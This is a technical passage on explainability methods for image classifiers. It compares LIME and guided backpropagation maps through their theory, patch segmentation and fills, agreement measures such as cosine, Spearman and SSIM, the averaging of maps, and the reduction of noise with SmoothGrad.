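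The general formula implies that LIME maps are additive, unlike GBP maps. With equal weights, the second output from the previous section, $y' = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, has the LIME map (3, −1). Adding this to the map of $y$, (−1, 2), gives (2, 1), which is also the LIME map of $y + y'$. Subtracting a crane map from a heron map therefore gives the map of the difference between the two outputs, apart from sampling error, the small effect of the penalty and any selection of patches. LIME's usual outputs are probabilities, so this is a difference in probabilities, not logits.

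Garreau and Mardaoui apply the formula, with black as the fill, to a shape detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies within one patch, that patch gets a coefficient of 1 and all others get 0. If the shape extends over $p$ patches and the kernel is wide, each of those patches gets about $1/2^{p-1}$, because the detector returns 1 only when the other $p - 1$ patches are also on. The two authors confirm these values on a handwritten digit, with five runs of 1,000 copies each.

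They describe this as dividing the importance evenly between the patches, but the total also shrinks as $p$ grows. Two patches get 0.5 each, for a total of 1, while four get 0.125 each, for a total of only 0.5. A patch counts towards $p$ even if it contains only a sliver of the shape. If a network needs to see the heron's entire neck, cutting the neck into more patches makes all of it fainter on the map, and an unrelated patch with a modest effect can then rank above it.

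For a linear model with pixel coefficients $\lambda_u$, the limit takes another simple form, whatever the kernel width:

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in \text{patch } j} \lambda_u \left(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u\right)$$

Here $\xi_u$ is the original value of pixel $u$ and $\bar{\xi}_u$ is its value after the fill. The gradient of this model is $\lambda_u$, whereas LIME multiplies each coefficient by the change in the pixel and sums the products over the patch.

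Deep networks are not linear, but Garreau and Mardaoui approximate them by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the original photograph to the filled one. The LIME value for each patch is then approximately the sum of the patch's integrated gradients, an existing attribution method. They compared the five highest-ranked patches under the two methods using the Jaccard index, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. On small CIFAR-10 images, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, where random choice would give about 0.05. An index of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three of their five patches.

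A LIME map is somewhat related to gradients, though less so in larger networks. These gradients are averaged over a path that leads well away from the photograph, whereas guided backpropagation modifies the gradient at the photograph itself.

### How the patches and the fill shape the picture

Every pixel in a patch gets the same value, so the patches limit the map's resolution. A 299 × 299 photograph divided into 60 patches has about 1,500 pixels per patch, and its LIME map contains at most 60 different values. The map cannot distinguish the heron's eye from the rest of its head if both lie in one patch. It also has no spatial noise within a patch, for any network, so its smoothness is not evidence that the attributions are good.

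The map changes value abruptly at patch borders, which quickshift tends to place where the colour changes. The outline of the heron may therefore appear in the map because the segmentation found it, even if the network never used it. GBP maps, as the previous section explained, also show edges that come from the photograph. When both maps show the same outline, some of that agreement may be unrelated to the network's decision.

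Automatic segmentation can also put parts of different objects in a single patch, especially in medical images and in scenes where objects overlap (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021, *LIMEcraft*). If the heron's bill shares a patch with some reeds, one coefficient covers both, and the map doesn't show which mattered. Stripes and noise also disrupt the segmentation, so a disturbed photograph may get different patches as well as different coefficients. *LIMEcraft* lets the user outline the relevant objects by hand, which helps with overlapping objects but makes the map depend on what the user considers relevant.

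The fill determines what "removing" a patch means, and the default mean fill can make LIME miss an important patch. Suppose a model adds the brightness of two pixels in one patch and multiplies the sum by 10. With values of 0.2 and 0.8, the output is 10. The mean fill sets both pixels to 0.5, so the output is still 10 and LIME gives the patch a coefficient of zero. With a black fill, the coefficient would be 10. A black fill can likewise miss patches that are already dark. In the two-input network, if "off" meant 1 instead of 0, switching off $x_2$ would change nothing, and the map with equal weights would be (−1, 0) instead of (−1, 2).

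Smaller patches make this problem worse. *LIMEtree* (2020) notes that a small patch is more likely to have a uniform colour, so filling it with its mean removes little. It also notes that if the patch borders follow an object's outline, the flat colours on either side still differ, so the outline remains visible. Making the patches smaller to match the resolution of GBP can therefore weaken the removal that LIME relies on.

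In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight simple fills on a photograph of a band-aid, including the patch's mean colour, black and the mean colour of the neighbouring patches. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important patch with any of them. No independent proof shows that it should have ranked first, although the plain gradient also suggested that this patch affected the prediction. When Lindl and colleagues used a generative model to paint a plausible background into the gaps, LIME ranked the band-aid first. A later section covers how such fills affect stability between runs.

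Comparing maps made with two or three different fills is still a sensible check, because a large change in a patch's coefficient shows that the coefficient depends on the fill. But the check can miss a problem, as in the band-aid example, because all the fills may fail in the same way.

### The cost of a map

A LIME map takes about 1,000 queries of the network, and a GBP map takes one forward and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as a query, LIME needs roughly 500 times as much as GBP, not counting the segmentation. Lindl and colleagues measured an average of 4.4 seconds per LIME map for InceptionV3 on an NVIDIA L40 graphics card. That is acceptable for a single photograph, but 1,000 photographs and an ensemble of five networks would take about six hours. Studies that sample many explanations therefore have a reason to use fewer queries per map, which increases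 the variation between runs.

The difference is smaller when a user wants maps for many classes. The network returns a probability for every class each time it classifies a copy, so LIME can reuse the same 1,000 queries and fit a separate linear model for each class. GBP needs a separate backward pass for each class.

### LIME for tables

An experiment in a later section uses LIME on tabular data, where each input is a row of numbers and categories. Rows have no patches to switch off, so the official code can divide each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. In an altered copy, the switch for a column is 1 if the new value falls in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise. The code draws each new value from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of its bin. The model receives these values, but the linear fit uses only the switches.

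Suppose a model predicts house prices, and the quartiles for a house's age are 18, 29 and 37 years. A 33-year-old house falls in the third bin, from 29 to 37 years. Its coefficient estimates how the predicted price differs when the age is in that bin instead of another, whereas a gradient gives the change in predicted price per year of age. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Explaining the Explainer* that the coefficients are proportional to the gradient for a linear model. They also prove that poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features.

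When the columns are binned, the sign of a coefficient can depend on which bin the value falls in. If the price rises steadily with age, a house in the lowest bin gets a negative coefficient for age, because belonging to that bin lowers the price, while a house in the highest bin gets a positive one. The gradient is positive for both. If the user turns binning off, the code draws values from a normal distribution scaled to the training data, and the coefficients behave more like slopes. A comparison of signs between tabular LIME and a gradient method is hard to interpret unless the paper states whether the columns were binned.

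Defaults differ here too. R-universe's *Package 'lime'*, the manual for a version of LIME in the programming language R, lists 5,000 altered copies per row and the Gower distance, which can handle numbers and categories together, as the defaults.

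## Putting the two maps on one scale and measuring their agreement

A guided backpropagation (GBP) value and a LIME coefficient have different units. GBP nominally gives the change in the heron logit per unit of pixel value, though the guided rule drops part of the true gradient. LIME gives the average change in the network's output when a whole patch is present instead of filled in. Rescaling the pixels from 0–1 to 0–255 and adjusting the network to match makes every GBP value 255 times smaller but leaves the LIME coefficients the same.

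Practitioners seem to know that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 of them said so. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. For image explanations, even these comparisons need some preparation to make sense.

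### Preparing the maps

Both methods should explain the same output. GBP usually starts from the logit, while LIME usually works with the probability. If covering a patch lowers only the crane logit, the heron probability rises, so LIME would tend to give the patch a negative coefficient even though the heron logit doesn't depend on the patch. The simplest fix is to give LIME a function that returns the heron logit.

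Signs also need the same treatment in both maps. LIME coefficients have signs, but many GBP maps show only magnitudes. Summing the three colour channels, instead of taking the largest magnitude, keeps the signs. To compare magnitudes only, it is better to take absolute values after pooling the pixels into patches. Two pixels with values of 0.5 and −0.5 sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 1. GBP values probably alternate in sign around edges, so taking absolute values before pooling would favour patches with a lot of texture.

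Pooling reduces the GBP map to one number for each of LIME's superpixels, and the sum is a better choice than the mean. For a linear model, by Garreau and Mardaoui's formula, LIME multiplies each pixel's weight by the change that the fill makes to that pixel, then adds up the results within each superpixel. GBP returns the weights themselves, because a linear model has no ReLUs. Suppose a large superpixel has 1,000 pixels with a weight of 0.001 each, and a small one has 100 pixels with a weight of 0.004 each. If every pixel has the value 0.5 and the fill is black, LIME gives the superpixels 0.5 and 0.2. The GBP sums are 1.0 and 0.4, which have the same ratio, while the means are 0.001 and 0.004, which reverse the ranking.

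A full conversion would also multiply each GBP value by how much the fill changes that pixel before summing, which in this example gives exactly 0.5 and 0.2. LIME's default mean fill would not change these uniform patches, so LIME and the converted GBP map would both give zero, while the plain sums would stay at 1.0 and 0.4. But multiplying also brings the photograph's brightness into the map, so it is no longer the GBP map that people normally look at. It seems best to report the agreement both with and without this step.

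Normalisation comes last, and some measures don't need it. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, scale each map so its values sum to one. This works for maps with only positive values, but the sum of a signed map can be close to zero. The map (−1, 1.01), for instance, would become (−100, 101). Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids the problem. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) instead transforms every map to a standard normal distribution. That puts all methods on one scale but hides whether a map had one dominant region or many equally strong ones.

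### How signs change the score

The two-input network shows how much these choices matter. Its GBP map is (1, 1), and its LIME map with equally weighted copies is (−1, 2). Cosine similarity measures the angle between two maps $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for maps that differ only in scale, 0 for maps at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. In this example, it is $(-1 + 2)/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{5}) = 0.32$ with signs and $(1 + 2)/(\sqrt{2}\sqrt{5}) = 0.95$ with absolute values. Each input is its own patch, and switching it off sets it to zero, so the full conversion multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the input values, (2, 1).

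| GBP map | Signs kept | Negative values set to zero | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as computed | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| (2, 1), multiplied by the change in each input | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The same two explanations can therefore appear unrelated or nearly identical, depending on whether the signs are kept. The 0.95 doesn't reflect the opposite signs that the two methods give $x_1$. Taking absolute values also raises the score that unrelated maps would get. If two maps have many patches with values drawn independently from a normal distribution around zero, their signed cosine is about 0 on average, but the cosine of their absolute values is about 0.64. A score of 0.7 from absolute values is then hardly better than chance. Shuffling the LIME coefficients among the patches and recomputing the score gives the chance level for a particular pair of maps.

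### Other measures of agreement

Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest values. Suppose that the prepared maps of the heron photograph have five patches:

| Patch | Pooled GBP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Neck | 10 | 10 |
| Beak | 8 | 8 |
| Wing | 1 | 0.8 |
| Reeds | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Water | 0.8 | 1 |

The cosine is above 0.999, because the neck and beak account for almost all of both maps. *Spearman rank correlation* compares only the order of the patches. With $n$ patches, no ties and a difference of $d_i$ between the two ranks of patch $i$, it is

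$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The wing and water swap third and fifth place, which gives a Spearman correlation of $1 - 6 \cdot 8/120 = 0.6$. Every patch counts equally, so the order of many unimportant patches can outweigh agreement on the few that matter. The measure is also undefined if one map has the same value everywhere, like the GBP map (1, 1). *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) describes Spearman correlation as a check for linear similarity and Pearson correlation as a check for monotonic similarity, which is the wrong way round.

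For the top $k$ patches of the heron, the *Jaccard index* from the previous section is 1 when $k$ is 2, and 0.5 when $k$ is 3. Krishna and colleagues use a similar measure, feature agreement, which divides the number of shared features by $k$ instead of by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two top-five lists with three patches in common have a feature agreement of 0.6 but a Jaccard index of only 0.43, so values from the two measures are not interchangeable. Both measures ignore the order within the lists and count different patches as a mismatch even if they are close together. Garreau and Mardaoui noticed that where their two lists differed, the patches still tended to be close together in the picture.

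The choice of $k$ can affect methods unequally. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) reports that LIME performs the same across thresholds because, unlike gradient-based methods, it scores whole patches. If a study compares the top 1% of pixels and LIME's top patch covers 2% of the image, the code has to choose arbitrarily among the tied pixels in that patch. Pooling first and reporting results for several values of $k$ avoids most of these problems.

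*Structural similarity* (SSIM) compares two pictures window by window. If $\mu$ stands for the mean of a window, $\sigma^2$ for its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ for the covariance of the two maps, the score for a window is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), whose set of methods includes both GBP and LIME, uses SSIM for visual similarity and Spearman for similarity of feature rankings.

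SSIM is a poor fit for comparing GBP directly with LIME. Inside a patch the LIME map is constant, so its variance and its covariance with GBP are both zero. With both maps scaled from 0 to 1, the usual $C_2$ of 0.0009 and a GBP standard deviation of 0.1, the variance part of the formula caps the score at about 0.08. The score would be low even if GBP were brightest in exactly the patches LIME ranks highest. Pooling GBP over the patches creates a different problem, because both maps then change value along the same borders, which come from the segmentation.

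Sriram and Conati repeat a scale on which an SSIM of at least 0.99 means excellent similarity and anything below 0.5 is bad. That scale comes from people comparing low- and high-resolution images, so we have little reason to trust it for heatmaps.

A single score also doesn't show where the maps differ. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, subtracted the maps of Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which both produce coarse heatmaps. For one of its networks, the two maps agreed in the centre of the infected cell and disagreed near the parasite's outer boundary. Subtracting the GBP and LIME maps of the heron would show whether they differ on the bird or only in the background.

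### What studies have found

We found no large study that measures how closely LIME and GBP maps of the same photographs agree. The available evidence is about similar pairs of methods.

Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, but not GBP. KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a weighted linear model to altered copies of the input. On criminal-justice records with seven features, they compared each method's top five. Feature agreement was among the higher scores, but it can't fall below 0.6 because two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three. On news articles, LIME's rank correlation with other methods was about 0.4 to 0.6. This is probably their most useful result for comparing LIME with gradients, because every method scored the same words and no pooling was needed.

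For photographs, Krishna and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same patches, but 0.001 between two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels. They suggest that disagreement may depend on the granularity of the image representation. But they never pooled the gradient maps into patches or compared them with LIME, so the experiment can't separate the effect of granularity from that of the choice of methods.

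Garreau and Mardaoui summed integrated gradients over each of LIME's patches. An earlier section gave their results for the top five patches. For the top ten, the Jaccard index between the two methods ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across three networks, where chance would give 0.06. Integrated gradients take the filled image into account, so they are closer than GBP to what LIME measures. GBP would probably agree with LIME less well, though nobody seems to have measured their agreement in this way.

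More recent studies mostly leave out GBP. *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025) compared the highest-rated pixels of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on chest X-rays and found consistently low agreement. All three often failed to mark clinically important regions, so their disagreement didn't mean that one method was right and the others wrong. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 methods on eight networks, including LIME and six gradient methods but not GBP. It scored each method separately on properties such as faithfulness and robustness, and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. These scores don't measure agreement, because two methods can earn the same score with quite different maps.

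Sriram and Conati tested both GBP and LIME on photographs, but they compared each method's maps before and after randomising part of the network. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) measured agreement between maps from different networks. It suggests that smooth maps may get higher rank correlations because neighbouring pixels have similar values, while LIME's noise may lower its scores, and the same applies here.

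### Averaging the methods into one map

One response to disagreement is to combine the maps. Rieger and Hansen argue for this by assuming that a true explanation $\hat{E}$ exists. If $J$ methods produce maps $E_j$ with the average $\bar{E}$, then

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \hat{E}\|^2 = \|\bar{E} - \hat{E}\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|E_j - \bar{E}\|^2$$

The left side is the typical error of a single method. The last term measures how much the methods differ and can't be negative, so the average map's error is at most this typical error. Because the equation holds for any $\hat{E}$, it gives no evidence that the average is close to the truth.

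The average can also be worse than the best method. Scaled by their absolute values, the GBP and LIME maps of the two-input network are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.33, 0.67), and their average is (0.08, 0.58). If the LIME map is correct, its error is 0 and GBP's is 0.72, so the typical error is 0.36. The average has an error of 0.18, which is lower than the typical error but higher than LIME's. It also gives $x_1$ a small positive value. This sign is wrong for both questions, because a small increase in $x_1$ lowers the output, and switching $x_1$ on also lowers it on average.

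Rieger and Hansen tested two ways of combining saliency maps from different methods on five ImageNet networks. They removed image segments in order of importance and measured how quickly the network's output fell. AGG-Mean is the plain average of the maps. AGG-Var divides the average at each pixel by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, so pixels where the methods disagree strongly count for less. On ResNet101, AGG-Mean scored 81.1, compared with 77.8 for the best individual method. On ResNet50, AGG-Mean and guided backpropagation tied at 80.9 and AGG-Var scored 81.0, although Rieger and Hansen write that both combinations beat every individual method on every network.

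These averages included GBP but not LIME, so they don't show that combining the two would help. AGG-Var never scored more than 0.5 points above AGG-Mean, perhaps because its constant was ten times the average standard deviation, which made the penalty for disagreement small. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* states that Rieger and Hansen averaged without balancing the scales, but their paper describes the normalisation to a sum of one.

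Later proposals change how the maps are combined. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) points out that a plain mean can be zero when every method gives a non-zero value, as with 1 and −1. It averages rankings instead and adds a penalty where the signs conflict. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) optimises the weight of each map, and *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) combines explanations from several models of tabular data.

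None of these changes removes the main objection to averaging LIME and GBP. Averaging makes sense for noisy estimates of the same quantity, such as repeated LIME runs on the same photograph. Averaging the effect of small changes with the effect of removing patches doesn't estimate either effect, and no choice of weights gives the result a clear unit.

### What a disagreement can mean

Two conflicting maps can both be correct. If the heron logit has levelled off, a gradient map that shows nothing on the neck and a LIME map that gives the neck a high value would both describe the network accurately. Freiesleben and König argue more generally in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) that each technique describes one aspect of a model and neglects others, so a benchmark needs to compare methods that share a purpose, such as estimating the same quantity.

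This defence works better for the plain gradient than for GBP. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, approximate the model with a simpler function and differ only in the neighbourhood and error measure they use. It also proves that no method can be best in every neighbourhood. GBP is not one of the eight and would be hard to include, because its map of the two-input network differs from the true slopes even where that network is exactly linear.

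Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose checks to make before calling a disagreement substantive. The methods should explain the same output at the same granularity, use matching baselines and notions of a missing feature, and have small sampling errors. Under a strict reading, no disagreement between LIME and GBP could count as substantive, because GBP has no baseline or fill to match. That seems too strict for someone who wants to know why two maps of the same heron differ, but the checks are useful for identifying differences that come only from how the maps were prepared.

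People also differ on whether disagreement is a problem. *XALIGN* (2026) treats it as a source of insight into the model. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) notes that it can let a dishonest developer pick an explanation that makes an unfair decision look acceptable. Choosing the method before seeing the maps guards against that. High agreement doesn't prove that explanations are good, either. According to *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), researchers have questioned whether agreement with methods such as LIME validates attention-based explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* makes agreement between explainers part of a model's training objective, so a high score may reflect how the model was trained.

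Computing the plain gradient as a third map helps find the source of a disagreement. In the two-input network, the gradient multiplied by the change in each input is (−2, 3), and its cosine with the LIME map is 0.99. The same conversion of the GBP map gave a cosine of 0, so the disagreement there comes almost entirely from the guided rule. If the gradient of a real network also disagreed with LIME, it would be more likely that the network responds differently to small changes and to the removal of whole patches, or that LIME had drawn too few copies.

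## Measuring noise, and choosing between a sharp and a smooth map

A LIME map of the heron looks smoother than a guided backpropagation (GBP) map, which has fine lines and speckle. This is partly because LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same value, whatever the network does. To find out whether LIME really has less spatial noise, we need to measure the texture of each map and compare the two at the same resolution.

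### Four measures of texture

*Total variation* adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For a map $a$ with rows $i$ and columns $j$, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(a) = \sum_{i,j} |a_{i+1,j} - a_{i,j}| + |a_{i,j+1} - a_{i,j}|$$

Dividing by the sum of $|a_{i,j}|$ removes the overall scale.

The *high-frequency share* comes from a Fourier transform, which writes the map as a sum of waves. The share is the energy in the waves finer than some cut-off, divided by the energy in all waves except the constant one.

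*Entropy* measures how widely the attribution is spread. With $p_i = |a_i| / \sum_j |a_j|$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

A map spread evenly over $k$ pixels has an entropy of $\ln k$.

The *Gini index*, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 if all pixels have the same magnitude and close to 1 if one pixel has everything. With $n$ magnitudes sorted from smallest to largest, it is

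$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,|a_{(i)}|}{n \sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_{(i)}|}$$

The table shows all four applied to strips of eight pixels. The cut-off for high frequencies is half the highest frequency a strip can contain.

| Strip | Values | Total variation, scaled | High-frequency share | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 15% | 1.39 | 0.50 |
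| Speckle | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1.75 | 100% | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Line | 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 43% | 0 | 0.88 |

Total variation and the high-frequency share increase with sharp detail as well as with noise. The line could be the exact edge of the heron's beak, yet it has a higher total variation than the speckle. Entropy and the Gini index measure how concentrated a map's values are, even if they are concentrated on the wrong pixels. They don't depend on where those values are, so they are the same for the block and the speckle.

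Entropy also depends on resolution. Copying each LIME coefficient to the 1,500 pixels of its patch adds $\ln 1500 \approx 7.3$ to the entropy without adding any information, while the Gini index stays the same if the patches are equal in size. The measured entropy and sparseness values given for both methods in a later section are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the resolution.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) average the Fourier amplitudes of a method's saliency maps over 1,000 images and all directions, then fit a straight line to amplitude against frequency. A steep downward slope means the maps have little fine detail. Gradient-based maps had more high-frequency content than maps from methods that alter the input, and Muzellec and colleagues regard the excess as an artefact. But methods that alter the input often cover whole regions at once,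 which limits the fine detail in their maps whatever the network.

### Where gradient noise comes from

In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant until some ReLU switches on or off, and then it jumps. A large network has so many ReLUs that a tiny change to a photograph can switch many of them. *SmoothGrad* moves in small steps from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see. The network classifies every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives for the one pixel shown change by a significant fraction of the largest derivative in the map. The paper conjectures that such changes explain the noise in saliency maps.

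Pooling adds a regular pattern. Suppose a backward signal of 1 reaches a 2 × 2 window. Average pooling gives each of the four positions 0.25, while max-pooling gives the whole signal to one position. Strides have a similar effect. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, pixels alternate between falling under one filter position and two, so the backward signal tends to alternate too.

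Muzellec and colleagues found that the high-frequency content of the gradient jumps at the max-pooling layers of a ResNet50. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so this part of the speckle probably comes from the architecture. Average pooling reduced it.

They also removed the high frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how a small disturbance changes the output. The predictions were nearly as good as with the full gradient, and better than with a zero, shuffled or random one. If the disturbances were smooth, this is only weak evidence that fine detail is unimportant, because a smooth disturbance hardly interacts with the high frequencies.

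*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) attributes the noise to irrelevant features. When a unit responds to ripples on the pond, its ReLU has a positive input and lets the backward signal through, even if ripples have little to do with herons. The paper's method, Rectified Gradient, removes such signals by applying a threshold at each layer during the backward pass.

The training method also affects how noisy a gradient map looks. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, studied networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their input. The plain gradients of these networks showed outlines of objects without any smoothing. But retraining produces a different network, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain the existing one.

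### What the guided rule removes

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) divides the remedies for gradient noise into methods that add noise and methods that change backpropagation. GBP is in the second group. It blocks negative signals at each ReLU, which prevents them from cancelling positive signals. Such cancellation can cause speckle.

For example, two neighbouring pixels on the heron's back might have positive signals that add up to 5.0 and 5.1, and negative signals that add up to −4.9 and −5.2. The gradient is then 0.1 at the first pixel and −0.1 at the second. If the rule blocks all the negative signals, GBP gives 5.0 and 5.1, which looks smooth. But the change of sign was real, because a small increase in the second pixel does lower the logit. Here GBP removes information about the network as well as speckle.

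The rule leaves the other causes of noise largely in place. Max-pooling still sends each signal to a single position, and the forward condition still changes whenever a ReLU switches. The rule removes an irrelevant feature only if its signal is negative, so ripples that slightly raise the heron logit can stay in the map. The crisp look also comes partly from GBP reconstructing the photograph.

*SmoothGrad* compared the four gradient-based methods by visually inspecting 200 images and found that GBP gave the sharpest maps. It also found that GBP was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background, but did not establish why.

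### Comparing the maps at LIME's resolution

If the 60 patches of a 299 × 299 photograph were square, only about 2% of neighbouring pixel pairs would lie across a patch border. All other pairs add nothing to the LIME map's total variation, because LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same value. Even a LIME map with random coefficients would benefit from this, so the fair control is to pool the GBP map over LIME's patches before comparing the two.

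Pooling alone removes a lot of noise. Suppose each pixel in a patch has a true value of 0.1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is almost useless for estimating the true value. The average of 1,000 pixels has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000} = 0.032$, which is small enough to detect the 0.1. Summing the pixels, which suits comparisons with LIME better, gives the same signal-to-noise ratio.

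Real neighbouring pixels are correlated, so the reduction is smaller. If the average correlation between pairs of pixels in a patch of $m$ pixels is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the patch average is

$$\sigma_{\text{patch}} = \sigma_{\text{pixel}} \sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

With 1,000 pixels, a correlation of 0.01 lowers the reduction from 32-fold to 9.5-fold, and a correlation of 0.1 lowers it to about 3-fold.

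Noise cancels only when the values keep their signs, which is another reason to take absolute values only after pooling. If they were taken first, a patch with a true value of 0.1 and a patch with a true value of 0 would both average about 0.80, making them practically indistinguishable.

After pooling, we can compute total variation over pairs of neighbouring patches instead of pixels. We should call LIME smoother only if its map still varies less than the pooled GBP map. Even then, the extra variation in GBP may be real, since a patch of neck that matters should have a very different value from a neighbouring patch of water that doesn't. For reference, we can shuffle the GBP values across the photograph before pooling, which shows how smooth a meaningless map looks at this resolution.

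### Averaging GBP over noisy copies

SmoothGrad reduces noise without lowering the resolution. It adds random noise to the photograph several times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps. If $R(x)$ is the GBP map of photograph $x$, the smoothed version is

$$\hat{R}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The maps of similar photographs are averaged pixel by pixel, so an edge that appears in the same place in every map stays sharp, whereas a blur would soften it. But GBP now has a random step, so two runs with different seeds give slightly different maps.

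The user chooses the number of copies and the noise level, which is usually given as $\sigma$ divided by the range of pixel values. *SmoothGrad* recommends a noise level of 10–20% and reports little visible change above 50 copies. Both figures come from looking at maps for one network, Inception v3, and the best noise level varied between images. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so averaging 15 copies leaves about 26% of the error of a single noisy map, and 50 copies leave about 14%. By the earlier estimate, 50 GBP maps take about a tenth as much computation as one LIME map.

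More noise does not always produce a smoother map. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, the maps of a standard ResNet became noisier as $\sigma$ rose, while those of an adversarially trained ResNet became smoother.

A possible cause, according to *AdaptGrad* (2024), is that Gaussian noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range. On a scale from 0 to 1 with $\sigma = 0.15$, a pixel at 0.5 leaves the range less than 0.1% of the time, but a bright pixel at 0.9 leaves it about 25% of the time. The network then processes values that no photograph contains. *AdaptGrad* calls the result inherent noise and puts its share at up to about 12.6%.

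The *SmoothGrad* paper shows that averaging also makes GBP maps look more coherent. In *Performance Evaluation of Combination Methods of Saliency Mapping Algorithms*, Nielsen, Epifano and colleagues tested this on three image datasets with 15 copies and $\sigma = 0.15$. They rated how well each map kept to the object ("visual coherence") and how clearly it showed the object's edges.

| Rating | Dataset | GBP | Smoothed GBP |
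|---|---|---|---|
| Visual coherence | MNIST | Low | Very low |
| Visual coherence | CIFAR10 | Low | Medium |
| Visual coherence | Tiny ImageNet | High | Very high |
| Edges | MNIST | Very low | Low |
| Edges | CIFAR10 | Medium | High |
| Edges | Tiny ImageNet | Very high | Very high |

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, smoothing lowered visual coherence from low to very low, while the other ratings rose or stayed the same. Nielsen and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked pixels and measured how far the class score fell, using networks retrained on images with random pixels missing. Smoothed GBP was among the three best methods on average. The visual ratings were largely unrelated to the pixel-removal scores, so a map that looks better after smoothing isn't necessarily more accurate.

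Smoothing can also hide differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues compared maps of a standard ResNet with the plain gradient of an adversarially trained one. The average structural similarity was 0.239 when both maps were plain gradients, and 0.377 when the standard network's map came from GBP. SmoothGrad also raised the similarity, by a factor of up to about 1.4. A viewer could easily conclude that the two networks work more alike than they do.

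### What the bounds on SmoothGrad cover

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, prove bounds on how much smoothing improves stability and reduces fidelity. Their stability error measures how much a map changes when the network is retrained with one training example replaced, so it belongs with agreement across sampled explanations. Their fidelity error is the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps. This differs from fidelity as defined earlier, because the unsmoothed map may poorly reflect what the output depends on.

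For the plain gradient, the bounds have the form

$$\text{stability error} \le B\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{\beta c + 1}}, \qquad \text{fidelity error} \le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

Here $B$ is the stability bound without smoothing, $K$ and $\Lambda$ depend on the network, and $m$ is the number of input values. The product $\beta c$ combines the smoothness of the training loss with the size of the training steps.

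According to the paper's introduction, the stability bound improves by a factor of $1/\sigma$, but the theorem gives that rate only when $\beta c$ is close to zero. If $\beta c = 1$, doubling $\sigma$ divides the bound by 1.41 instead of 2. The fidelity bound doubles in either case. Both bounds are upper limits, so the actual errors may be much smaller and needn't change at the same rates.

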